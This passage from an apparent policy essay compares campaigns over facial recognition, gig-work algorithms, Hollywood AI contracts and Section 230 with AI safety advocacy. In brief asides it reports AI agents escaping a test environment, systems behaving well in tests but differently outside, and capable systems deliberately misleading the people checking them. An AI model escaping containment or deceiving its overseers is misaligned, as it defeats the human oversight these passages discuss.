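Officers can make mistakes with accurate software too. Garvie's team at Georgetown found that New York police had searched with altered images and with photographs of celebrities who resembled a suspect, a problem that better software doesn't fix. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Williams and agreed not to arrest people based on a face match alone, which limits how officers use the result.

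So the argument from errors still supports rules about evidence, but it no longer makes a good case for a total ban. The argument from power doesn't depend on accuracy, and if Hofer is right, it grows stronger as the software improves. But fear of crime can weaken it. Residents of New Orleans could believe that facial recognition gave the police great power and still want them to have it because of the murder rate.

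### Europe's exceptions

European campaigners focused on power from the start. Reclaim Your Face, which European Digital Rights and other civil-society groups launched in late 2020, asked the European Union to ban biometric mass surveillance, the indiscriminate scanning of people's faces or other bodily traits in public. Its official petition collected only about 80,000 of the million signatures needed to require a formal response from the European Commission. The European Parliament nevertheless voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live biometric identification in public places. National governments wanted exceptions for police, and the AI Act of 2024 included them.

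Since February 2025 the act has banned police from using live biometric identification in public except when strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

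A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours.

The list is close to what Engardio had asked for in San Francisco, plus the violent-crime exception that New Orleans added later. European legislators made compromises at the start that were later imposed on some American campaigners. That may make the law more stable, because the next terrorist attack won't expose an obvious gap in it, but it has not been in force long enough to tell.

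The larger gap in the AI Act's ban is that it covers only live identification, while searches of recorded video fall under lighter rules. Police can learn much the same thing by identifying marchers from recordings that evening as by identifying them on the spot. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament voted to ban Pride marches and let the authorities use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Civil-liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act, but which of the Act's rules apply depends partly on the exact technical method.

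### Federal agents and license plates

American cities can restrict only their own employees. In early 2026 the federal government sent thousands of immigration agents to Minneapolis and the surrounding area. According to *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), the agents scanned people's faces with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that searches several government databases. The city's ban on facial recognition by its own police did not protect residents from these scans.

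ICE also wants local police to use such tools. Documents obtained by Cox and reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) describe an app that would let local officers check a person's immigration status. The plan covers more than 1,200 departments in 32 states and a database of 250 million entries, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). In July 2026, three people who had observed immigration raids sued the Department of Homeland Security, saying it had illegally recorded them and revoked their trusted-traveler status. If their account is true, the San Francisco coalition was right in 2019 to connect facial recognition with both protest and immigration enforcement.

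In 2020, Democratic members of Congress introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition, but it never passed. New efforts remain mostly local. In New York City, immigrant advocates are pressing for bills on face and voice scans in businesses and homes (Guerrero, 2026, *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*).

The most successful recent campaign is against license-plate cameras, the kind of device that misread Denise Green's plate. Flock Safety sells these cameras to police and lets them search data from other communities. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group that Hofer runs, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). These communities objected to the cost, the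 data sharing and officers' misuse of the system. Los Angeles police had dropped Flock in July. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) links the wider revolt to fears that immigration officials were using the data.

Conservatives have joined the opposition to surveillance. Krome (2026), in *Conservative And Liberal States Seem United In Their Dislike Of Flock Cameras*, found that both sides worry about mass surveillance, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley began investigating Flock in August. This opposition is broader than the San Francisco coalition, which was mostly on the left. But bipartisan support may not last, since both parties in Virginia voted for a ban and later voted to relax it.

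Flock's opponents mostly complain about power, so better cameras won't resolve their complaints. But a city they persuade to cancel a contract can sign another one, and Krome reports that some places have switched to Axon, a rival supplier. Tempe, Arizona, tried Axon's cameras but then decided to give up fixed plate readers altogether. Its mayor accepted that the readers had helped police but thought the potential for abuse was too great, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026).

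Hofer hopes cancellations will also make Flock less useful elsewhere, because every city that leaves takes its data out of the shared network. The company says new city customers outnumber departures by about 10 to one. Secure Justice counted 165 departures in the first eight months of 2026. At that ratio, Flock would have added about 1,650 cities, which seems high for a company with just over 5,000 communities in all. Flock is probably counting fewer departures, but its network may still be growing.

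### Bans on use and the risk from advanced AI

The early city bans have mostly lasted. San Francisco, Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis, Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, all appear to have kept theirs several years after the protests faded. Police have sometimes worked around the bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run searches on their behalf. Public anger helped pass several of these laws, but they needed less of it to stay in force because opponents had to win a vote to repeal them. California's body-camera law had an expiry date, so it could end without a repeal vote.

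AI safety advocates face a choice similar to the one between Engardio and Hofer. They often point to failures, such as the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026. If companies fix the failures that tests reveal, legislators may conclude that the danger has passed, as Virginia's did when they wrote a test score into law. That could be a serious mistake with advanced AI, because a system might behave well in a test and differently outside it. Advocates could instead argue that very capable systems are dangerous because of what they can do. Better test scores would not weaken that argument, though voters who wanted the benefits might still reject it.

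The comparison has limits. The bans stopped some police departments from using a product, but companies kept developing it and federal agents kept buying it. Many AI safety advocates want to restrict development itself, which no city can do alone. Legislators could also meet people harmed by facial recognition, such as Williams, whereas nobody has yet been harmed by a superintelligence. Because no AI safety group belonged to the San Francisco coalition, we cannot tell from its record whether civil-rights groups would defend a rule about loss of control after winning their own demands.

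## Gig-work algorithms and labor: which demands are traded away?

Since 2019, complaints about the software that manages app drivers and couriers have gone through several rounds of bargaining in California and the European Union. The people complaining also wanted better pay, insurance and a union. Because bargaining means giving up some demands to win others, demands about technology always competed with these.

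### How an app manages its drivers

*Algorithmic management* means using software to do a supervisor's work. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use it to hire workers, give them tasks, set their pay and fire them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026).

When a passenger requests a ride, the software offers it to a nearby driver, who has a few seconds to accept. Uber originally paid drivers a set rate per mile and minute. In many places it now offers an amount that the software calculates for each trip and that drivers cannot work out themselves. The software also offers bonuses, for example for completing a certain number of trips, and can limit them to some drivers. It tracks ratings, cancellations and complaints. If these are bad enough, or a fraud check flags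 the account, the company can *deactivate* the driver, shutting off access to the app and therefore to the work.

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, studied ride-hailing drivers for several years. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), Dubal objects to companies using data about individual workers to pay them different hourly wages for much the same work. Uber had promised Domingo, a driver in Dubal's *The House Always Wins*, $100 for reaching 96 rides in a week, and Domingo was one ride short. In other weeks, friends of Domingo's got a bonus offer and Domingo did not.

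Suppose each ride pays $7, an invented figure. Domingo has earned $665 from 95 rides, and the next ride would bring in $107, including the $100 bonus, for a total of $772. A friend who drove the same 96 rides without a bonus offer would make $672, so Domingo would earn about 15 percent more for the same work. The company that would owe Domingo the bonus also decides who gets the next passenger. If no request arrives, Domingo cannot tell whether the software is withholding one or the evening is just quiet.

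Software can also be wrong about what a worker did. A California legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score drivers on safety. The system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost a bonus as a result.

### An older dispute about employment

App companies treat drivers as independent contractors. Employees in California are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance, and contractors mostly are not. Unions had fought over this distinction in trucking and other industries long before these apps existed.

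AB 5, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2019, wrote a strict test from a 2018 court ruling into law. A worker counts as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Drivers' complaints about the software became useful evidence, because setting pay and penalizing refusals looks a lot like an employer's control. This was effective frame bridging, but AB 5 offered drivers the rights of employees and contained no rules about algorithms.

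Those rights would not have ended personalized pay. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* points out that drivers with employee status could demand a wage floor, overtime and a union. But the minimum wage is low and the law has exceptions for waiting time, so Uber and Lyft could still use individual bonuses to steer drivers. Fordham Law News, citing Dubal, reported that American law generally allows personalized pay unless it breaks minimum-wage or anti-discrimination rules.

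Still, AB 5 briefly changed the software. In 2020, to show that its California drivers were independent, Uber let them see a passenger's destination before accepting and experimented with letting them set their own prices. In 2021, when it no longer needed that evidence, it withdrew the pricing option and restricted advance information about destinations.

### Proposition 22 and the deal of 2025

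California voters approved Proposition 22 in November 2020 with 58.6 percent of the vote. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, about ten times as much as unions and other opponents spent. The measure made app drivers contractors if the companies met certain conditions, and gave drivers some benefits in exchange, including help with health insurance for those who drove enough hours.

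It also guaranteed 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only from the moment a driver accepts a request until the trip ends. In 2025, when the state minimum was $16.50, a driver who was logged in for 40 hours in a week and spent 25 of them on trips was guaranteed $19.80 an hour for those 25 hours. That is $495, or about $12.40 for each hour logged in. A separate payment of at least 30 cents a mile was meant to cover expenses.

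Proposition 22 responded to one complaint about the software by requiring companies to offer deactivated drivers an appeal. But it let the companies design the process and vary pay as they liked above the guaranteed minimum.

In July 2024 the California Supreme Court upheld the measure. The case was about whether voters could remove drivers from the state's workers' compensation system, so the judges had no reason to consider how the software set pay. An appeals court had already struck down a part that would have made it very hard for legislators to give drivers bargaining rights, which made a new deal possible.

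California Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders announced a deal on August 29, 2025, that joined AB 1340, a bill to let drivers unionize, with SB 371, a bill to reduce Uber's and Lyft's insurance costs. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) had sponsored AB 1340, and the two companies had sponsored SB 371, according to the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (2025) reported that the companies then agreed to back a state-supervised route to unionization. Newsom signed both bills that fall.

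About 800,000 drivers gained the right to bargain over pay and benefits across the industry, which the SEIU called the largest expansion of private-sector bargaining in California's history, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Uber, Lyft Driver Unionization Bill Sent to Governor* (2025). They remained contractors. In exchange for the bargaining right, required insurance fell from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident, according to Hayek (2025) in *Newsom, Lawmakers Reach Deal to Allow Uber, Lyft Drivers to Unionize*. This insurance pays when a motorist with little or no coverage causes a crash, so injured passengers and drivers bear part of the cost of the deal.

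The deal also favored one union over others. CalMatters' *Allow Uber and Lyft drivers to unionize* reports that at least one other drivers' group and some labor experts said late amendments would make it hard for anyone but the SEIU to represent drivers.

For drivers who wanted employee status, this comes close to a side deal, since it gave the SEIU a good reason to work within the contractor system. It mostly postponed the question of the algorithm. Drivers can now negotiate over pay formulas and deactivation, but they may trade those demands for a higher guaranteed rate. A union that keeps pressing can win some disclosure. In 2020, IBM's unionized staff in Japan complained that the company would not explain how it used AI to evaluate them and decide raises. A labor commission investigated, and IBM eventually agreed to tell the union which 40 categories of data the system used, Fordham Law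 News reported.

### Europe separates the two demands

The European Commission proposed its Platform Work Directive in December 2021, with one part about who is an employee and another about algorithms. The first part listed five signs of control, such as capping pay or supervising work electronically. Any two would have created a *presumption of employment*, meaning the law would treat the worker as an employee unless the company proved otherwise.

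National governments fought over this for more than two years. In June 2023 they agreed among themselves on a tougher test, which required three signs out of seven. Negotiators settled on two out of five in December, but too few governments supported the result. The final version dropped the common list. Each country must instead create its own presumption of employment, which applies when the facts show, under that country's rules, that a platform directs and controls the work. A courier could therefore be an employee in one country and self-employed in another while doing identical work. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) recounts that no government voted against the final text in October 2024 and only Germany abstained.

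The rules on algorithms came through largely intact:

- Platforms must tell people which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and the main factors that those systems consider.
- They may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether someone will join a union.
- A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker can demand written reasons and a review.

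These rights cover self-employed workers as well as employees, so a courier who fails to win employee status still has them. They probably survived because they cost companies and governments much less than employee status would. An employer has to pay social contributions and sick leave for every new employee, whereas writing an explanation for closing an account takes someone a few minutes.

EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). They appear to have been Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, based on Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). About half the others were debating legislation the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found. Germany had not even published a draft by late September,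 according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

Missing the deadline still leaves workers with some protections. Spain's 2021 law on delivery riders, for example, already gives workers' representatives information about algorithms, and an Amsterdam appeals court used EU privacy law in 2023 to rule against Uber over automated deactivations. But the delay holds up both the surviving rules on algorithms and the presumption of employment, and it gives opponents another chance to bargain. In March the European Trade Union Confederation, or ETUC (2026), insisted that the presumption was not up for renegotiation, and by December unions were warning that some governments planned to weaken existing labor law.

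### The "No Robo Bosses" bills

California legislators tried to regulate workplace algorithms directly in 2025 with SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire workers, and from using software to punish them for unionizing, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Newsom vetoed it that October, ten days after signing the drivers' bargaining law. He objected, among other things, to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even innocuous tools, HR Dive reported.

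Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, tried again in 2026 with SB 947. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. Early versions covered independent contractors, including people who work through apps. They also came close to addressing Dubal's complaint. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, they would have barred employers from using data about an individual to set pay unless the employer could justify the difference by the task or its costs.

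The pay rule was gone by the June committee analysis. Contractors were still in the bill then, but legislators removed them in its last amendment, in August. The marked-up text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that they deleted "independent contractor" from the definition of a worker and took deactivation off the list of decisions that needed a human check. One clause about the burden of proof still mentions a "deactivation decision", apparently by oversight. The middle column below combines several drafts.

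| Subject | Earlier drafts | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal |
| Pay based on individual data | Banned unless the employer could justify it | No rule |
| Predicting workers' behavior | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Banned only as a means of punishing people for using their legal rights |
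| Human check | Independent investigation | A person must corroborate the software's result |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Description of the data |
| Right to sue | Workers could sue | Only officials can enforce the law |

California's Assembly passed the No Robo Bosses Act 53 to 14 and the Senate passed it 28 to 10, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on September 30. From July 2027, an employer that relies mainly on software to discipline or fire someone must have a person corroborate the result, using either the data behind it or other relevant information, and must tell the employee. Each violation can cost the employer $500, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

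The demand for human review became law, but the law covers only employees. It excludes the drivers whose deactivations had helped make algorithmic management a public issue, because Proposition 22 had made them contractors. The European negotiators avoided this result by giving most of the algorithm rights to everyone who works through a platform.

A union can also trade away the new law through a contract that explicitly waives it, provided that the contract sets pay and working conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management. The law does not define how much protection is enough.

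SB 947 was part of a larger push. Unions had told Newsom, who is expected to run for president, that their support would depend partly on nine AI bills. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that they got seven, and that the two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. The laws signed that month include one that bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions and another that requires more information about layoffs caused by AI (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026).

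Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that having a hoarse voice made it a struggle to work with technology designed to score Pillion's empathy. Pillion called the laws "a big win" despite the vetoes.

### Hollywood's contracts

AI was one of the main grievances from the start for the screenwriters and actors who went on strike in 2023. The Writers Guild of America wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, from giving writers AI output as source material, and from training AI on their work. The studios first offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The writers were on strike for 148 days and the actors for 118.

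Under the contract that ended the writers' strike, a studio can generate a draft with AI, but it must tell the writer that the draft came from AI. It also cannot treat the writer's work as a rewrite, which pays less than an original script. This removes much of the financial reason to start with an AI draft. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to. Actors won control over *digital replicas*, computer-made copies of their faces or voices, and payment when studios use them, according to Understanding AI's summary of the terms.

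The writers did not win their demand about training AI on their work. The two sides left the issue open, and the guild reserved the right to argue later that the law or the contract forbids such training. This was the writers' AI demand most likely to affect how companies build AI. Studios could agree to limit some of their own uses of the technology, but most of the companies training large language models took no part in the negotiations.

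The rest of the AI demands survived because members cared about them enough to go without pay for months, and because their employers had the power to grant them. App drivers had both advantages to a lesser degree. They work separately, many drive only part-time, and until 2025 they had no legal way to bargain together.

### Do labor's remedies reach the dangers that AI safety advocates fear?

McNerney said of SB 947 that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around." An AI safety advocate could say the same thing and mean something different. Under the law, a manager might check a software result against the data behind it or against a personnel file. That works if the manager understands the job better than the software does. A personnel file doesn't help with the systems AI safety researchers worry about, which are more capable than the people checking them and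 might deliberately mislead them.

This is a remedy mismatch, but it is worse for some dangers than for others. Some of California's other new laws reserve work for people. One prohibits the state university system from replacing faculty with AI, and another requires public school employees to be human. These laws work against gradual disempowerment, at least in the jobs they cover. The Hollywood contracts do something similar by making it less profitable to replace writers. Advance notice of layoffs and severance pay do not work against gradual disempowerment.

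Even job protections have a narrow reach. A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a new studio that never hires union writers can ignore its terms. Labor also has no agreed AI policy that would extend these protections. Brian Merchant told Understanding AI in the spring of 2026 that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, probably could not say clearly what it wanted on AI. The California package that fall came closer to an answer, but it was still a list of protections for particular workers.

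None of these laws or contracts requires a developer to test a model before training or releasing it. For safety advocates, the most worrying uses of AI may be inside developers' own laboratories, where AI systems increasingly do the research that produces their successors. A rule about automated firing would not cover that research. California deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models in a separate law, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026).

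Unions can still help pass laws that their own contracts could never replace. The actors' union endorsed the AI safety bill SB 1047 after its members had secured AI terms from the studios. One endorsement is slim evidence, but it suggests that allies don't always leave a coalition once their own demands are met.

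## Content moderation and platform power: does a shared opponent produce shared law?

Unions and app companies could bargain because each side knew what it wanted. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats have both opposed the largest social media platforms for years but want different things from them. Politicians in both parties have promised to repeal the law that protects these platforms from lawsuits, but Congress has never done so.

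### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites and apps from most liability for what their users post. Congress wrote it after two court cases. In 1991 a federal judge held that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a libel on one of its forums, because CompuServe did not review what appeared there. In 1995 a New York judge ruled the opposite way on Prodigy, where an anonymous user had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive posts, so the judge treated it as a publisher, like a newspaper. After these rulings, companies were safer from liability if they did not review what their users wrote.

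In Section 230, Congress removed this trap by barring courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of someone else's post. It also protected platforms that act in good faith to remove material they consider objectionable. Suppose a user falsely writes that a restaurant owner poisons customers. The owner can sue the user but not the platform, even after telling the platform that the post is false. Section 230 also protects the platform if it deletes the post. The Congressional Research Service lists exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property, some privacy laws and sex trafficking.

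Democrats mostly complain about what platforms leave up, and Republicans about what platforms take down. In January 2020 Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, said that Section 230 should be revoked immediately because Facebook was spreading claims it knew to be false. That December Donald Trump, who accused platforms of silencing conservatives, vetoed the annual defense bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode the veto.

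Legislators proposed bills with opposing aims. Consumer Reports' *CR's Section 230 2020 Legislative Round-Up* covers bills that would discourage moderation, bills meant to make platforms remove more, and, as a separate category, full repeal. The Congressional Research Service (2021) counted 26 bills to amend Section 230 in the 2019–2020 Congress. None became law. At least seven more were active in the Congress that began in 2025, according to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation.

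Despite all these bills, Goldman's *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary* (2026) counts two important reductions in the law's scope in a decade. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed protection for promoting commercial sex. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent and "apparently overrides" Section 230 without amending it. Both laws deal with sexual exploitation, and the parties agreed that platforms should remove more of that material.

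Goldman also observes that no politically powerful group still defends Section 230 in public. It has survived largely because its critics disagree about what should replace it.

### Ten sponsors and two predictions

The main repeal bill is the Sunset Section 230 Act, which five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced in December 2025. It would end Section 230 two years after becoming law. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, the sponsors mostly discuss harm to children, but two of them expect very different results from repeal. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, says it would stop companies from censoring conservatives. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, says it would protect vulnerable people from misinformation as well as exploitation.

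Platforms can't satisfy both sides, because they can't remove both more and less of the same material. Experts cited by The Washington Times (2026) warned that companies might over-censor or stop moderating entirely, much as they might have done under the rulings of the 1990s. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic sponsor, sees the bill as a way to pressure companies, which would have two years to negotiate sensible reforms or lose their protection. This is a coherent way to start negotiations, but the sponsors would still have to agree on which reforms to demand.

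By late 2026 the bill had not advanced. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) records its referral to the Commerce Committee. The committee's chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, accuses platforms of censorship but worries about full repeal, according to the Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children’s Safety*. In spring, Medill, Northwestern University's news service, reported that the bill had not reached the Senate floor, and in August PolicyRisk's *Sunset Section 230 Act* still listed it as only introduced. House members have introduced two other repeal bills, according to the advocacy group Public Knowledge. All three bills will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first, and the Senate bill's leading Democrat, Richard Durbin, is retiring.

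In 2024, the Supreme Court made both parties' remedies harder to obtain. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two Republican-led states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that they had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals or would probably cause more. So the Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

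Five days later the Court ruled in *Moody v. NetChoice* on Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. But the majority said that a platform choosing what goes into a feed is exercising free speech, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of opinions.

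Repealing Section 230 would leave that constitutional protection in place. A platform could still remove conservative posts, and it would have a new reason to remove anything that might get it sued, so Blackburn would probably see more content removed. Welch would have more success against exploitation than against misinformation, because most false claims are legal and people who object to them usually have no grounds to sue.

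### How AI safety came to sound like censorship

Social media companies call the staff who deal with harassment, hate speech and false claims "trust and safety" teams. AI companies took on similar work and similar language. They train chatbots to refuse requests for nerve agent instructions, and may use much the same methods to train them to refuse requests for racist jokes. Someone who had been angry at social media safety teams for years had some reason to be suspicious of safety teams at AI companies.

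Biden's 2023 executive order added to the confusion by covering both discrimination and tests for dangerous capabilities. Trump revoked the order and, according to Brookings, later attacked its equity provisions as "toxic" ideology that would have ended AI development. Combining the two issues gave AI ethics and AI safety a shared policy, but it also let an opponent attack both by criticizing one. Trump might well have revoked a narrower order too, since he revoked this one along with many others on the first day of his new term.

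*Murthy* had left open how far officials may press a company, and House Republicans continued the inquiry themselves. On March 13, 2025, Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies to ask for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips.

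Jordan's concern really was censorship. The inquiry later turned to foreign governments. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that OpenAI received a subpoena in November 2025 over speech rules in the European Union, Britain and Brazil. In March 2026 Jordan reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, that they had to hand over their communications with European regulators, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). The inquiry did not target research on loss of control, but an AI company that had worked with the Biden administration on safety now had to expect Congress to search its correspondence with the administration for evidence of censorship.

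### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed an executive order against "woke" AI on July 23, 2025, and told the public that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main ideology to keep out of AI and calls it "an existential threat to reliable AI". Its examples include an image generator that changed the race of popes and Vikings, and a chatbot that would not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

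The order's legal effect is much narrower than its language. It applies to the language models that federal agencies buy, and it tells the government to be hesitant about regulating models sold to anyone else. Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must give truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a developer must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

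A company can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the instructions and tests it uses. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued that December, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to request a developer's acceptable use policy, a way for users to report biased answers, and a model card or similar document. Model cards often describe how a company trained a model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) was applying the guidance to its contracts that May.

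AI safety advocates have long asked companies to publish such documents, and an order against "woke" AI gave the government a modest reason to collect them. But a company can comply without testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon or escape control. The guidance also expires after two years and exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable.

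The word "woke" then spread to a dispute over military use of AI. Anthropic did not want its models used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "Department of War AI will not be woke" (Fortune, 2026). AI experts told NPR that officials seemed to be using the term for any safety protection on a powerful model (WBHM, *Hegseth threatens to cancel Anthropic’s $200 million contract over “woke AI” concerns*). On February 27, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026).

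The Daily Wire quotes Hegseth accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, which had little to do with what a chatbot says about race. His argument was about who controls a weapon, and it is a serious one, since many people who favor Anthropic's limits would still rather have elected officials set them. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it, according to Defense One (2026). He was in effect saying that the company used moral concerns to disguise its self-interest. The word "woke" covered all these complaints, which made it harder to tell which one a safety advocate needed to answer.

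### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had warned against "hand-wringing about safety" and against using AI for censorship. Fortune (2025) noted that the position of Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, resembled the Trump administration's. The UK government promised in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth.

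Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programs in the department would deal with bias. He also cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not just from people misusing them. So Britain kept loss of control in the institute's scope and explicitly left bias out.

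To AI ethics researchers, this looks a lot like a side deal in which AI safety advocates kept the institute by giving up work on bias. There is no evidence that anyone at the institute bargained for this, and if Hogarth is right, it had never done much work on bias. But ethics researchers would now find it harder to ask for that work.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But under voluntary agreements with developers, the center would still test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also help defend American companies against foreign regulation.

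The government technology outlet FedScoop wrote that the institute's main role looked "more or less the same". Carvao (2025) argued instead that the name change marked a shift from long-term risk and accountability to innovation and competition. FedScoop seems right about the tests and Carvao about the priorities. In his statement, Lutnick asks the center to look for covert, malicious behavior in adversaries' AI systems but does not mention that American systems might behave that way, which is a central worry in AI safety. The plan to help the industry explains the changes better than the talk of censorship that accompanied it.

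### Where both parties wanted the same thing

Ted Cruz, the committee chairman who worries about repealing Section 230, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who wants to repeal it, wrote the Take It Down Act together. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

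Cruz and Klobuchar could agree on this bill without agreeing about free speech on the internet. Almost nobody defends the images, a victim can point to the exact file, and both senators wanted platforms to delete it. Melania Trump's endorsement helped with Republicans, and several large platforms supported the bill, which would cost them little. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Woolf the bill was "pretty unobjectionably good".

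When both parties support a law, there may be no legislators left to point out its faults. Civil-liberties groups did object to the Take It Down Act. They warned that platforms with 48 hours to decide would often delete content before checking whether a request was valid, and that the act has no penalty for false requests. FOSTA gives some support to the concern about excessive deletion. According to Brookings, a wide range of companies closed or restricted services after it passed, including some that had little or nothing to do with sex trafficking.

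Juries also acted while Congress was stuck. Mickle's *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for an addictive product that had harmed a young user, and a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from sexual predators. The Los Angeles plaintiff got around Section 230 by suing over how the companies had designed their products instead of over other people's posts. The $6 million award was tiny for companies that together earn more than $50 billion a quarter, but thousands of similar cases were waiting. In August a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. On Techdirt's *section 230* page, Mike Masnick criticizes the decision and explains that the law's main benefit had been to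 end weak cases before they became expensive.

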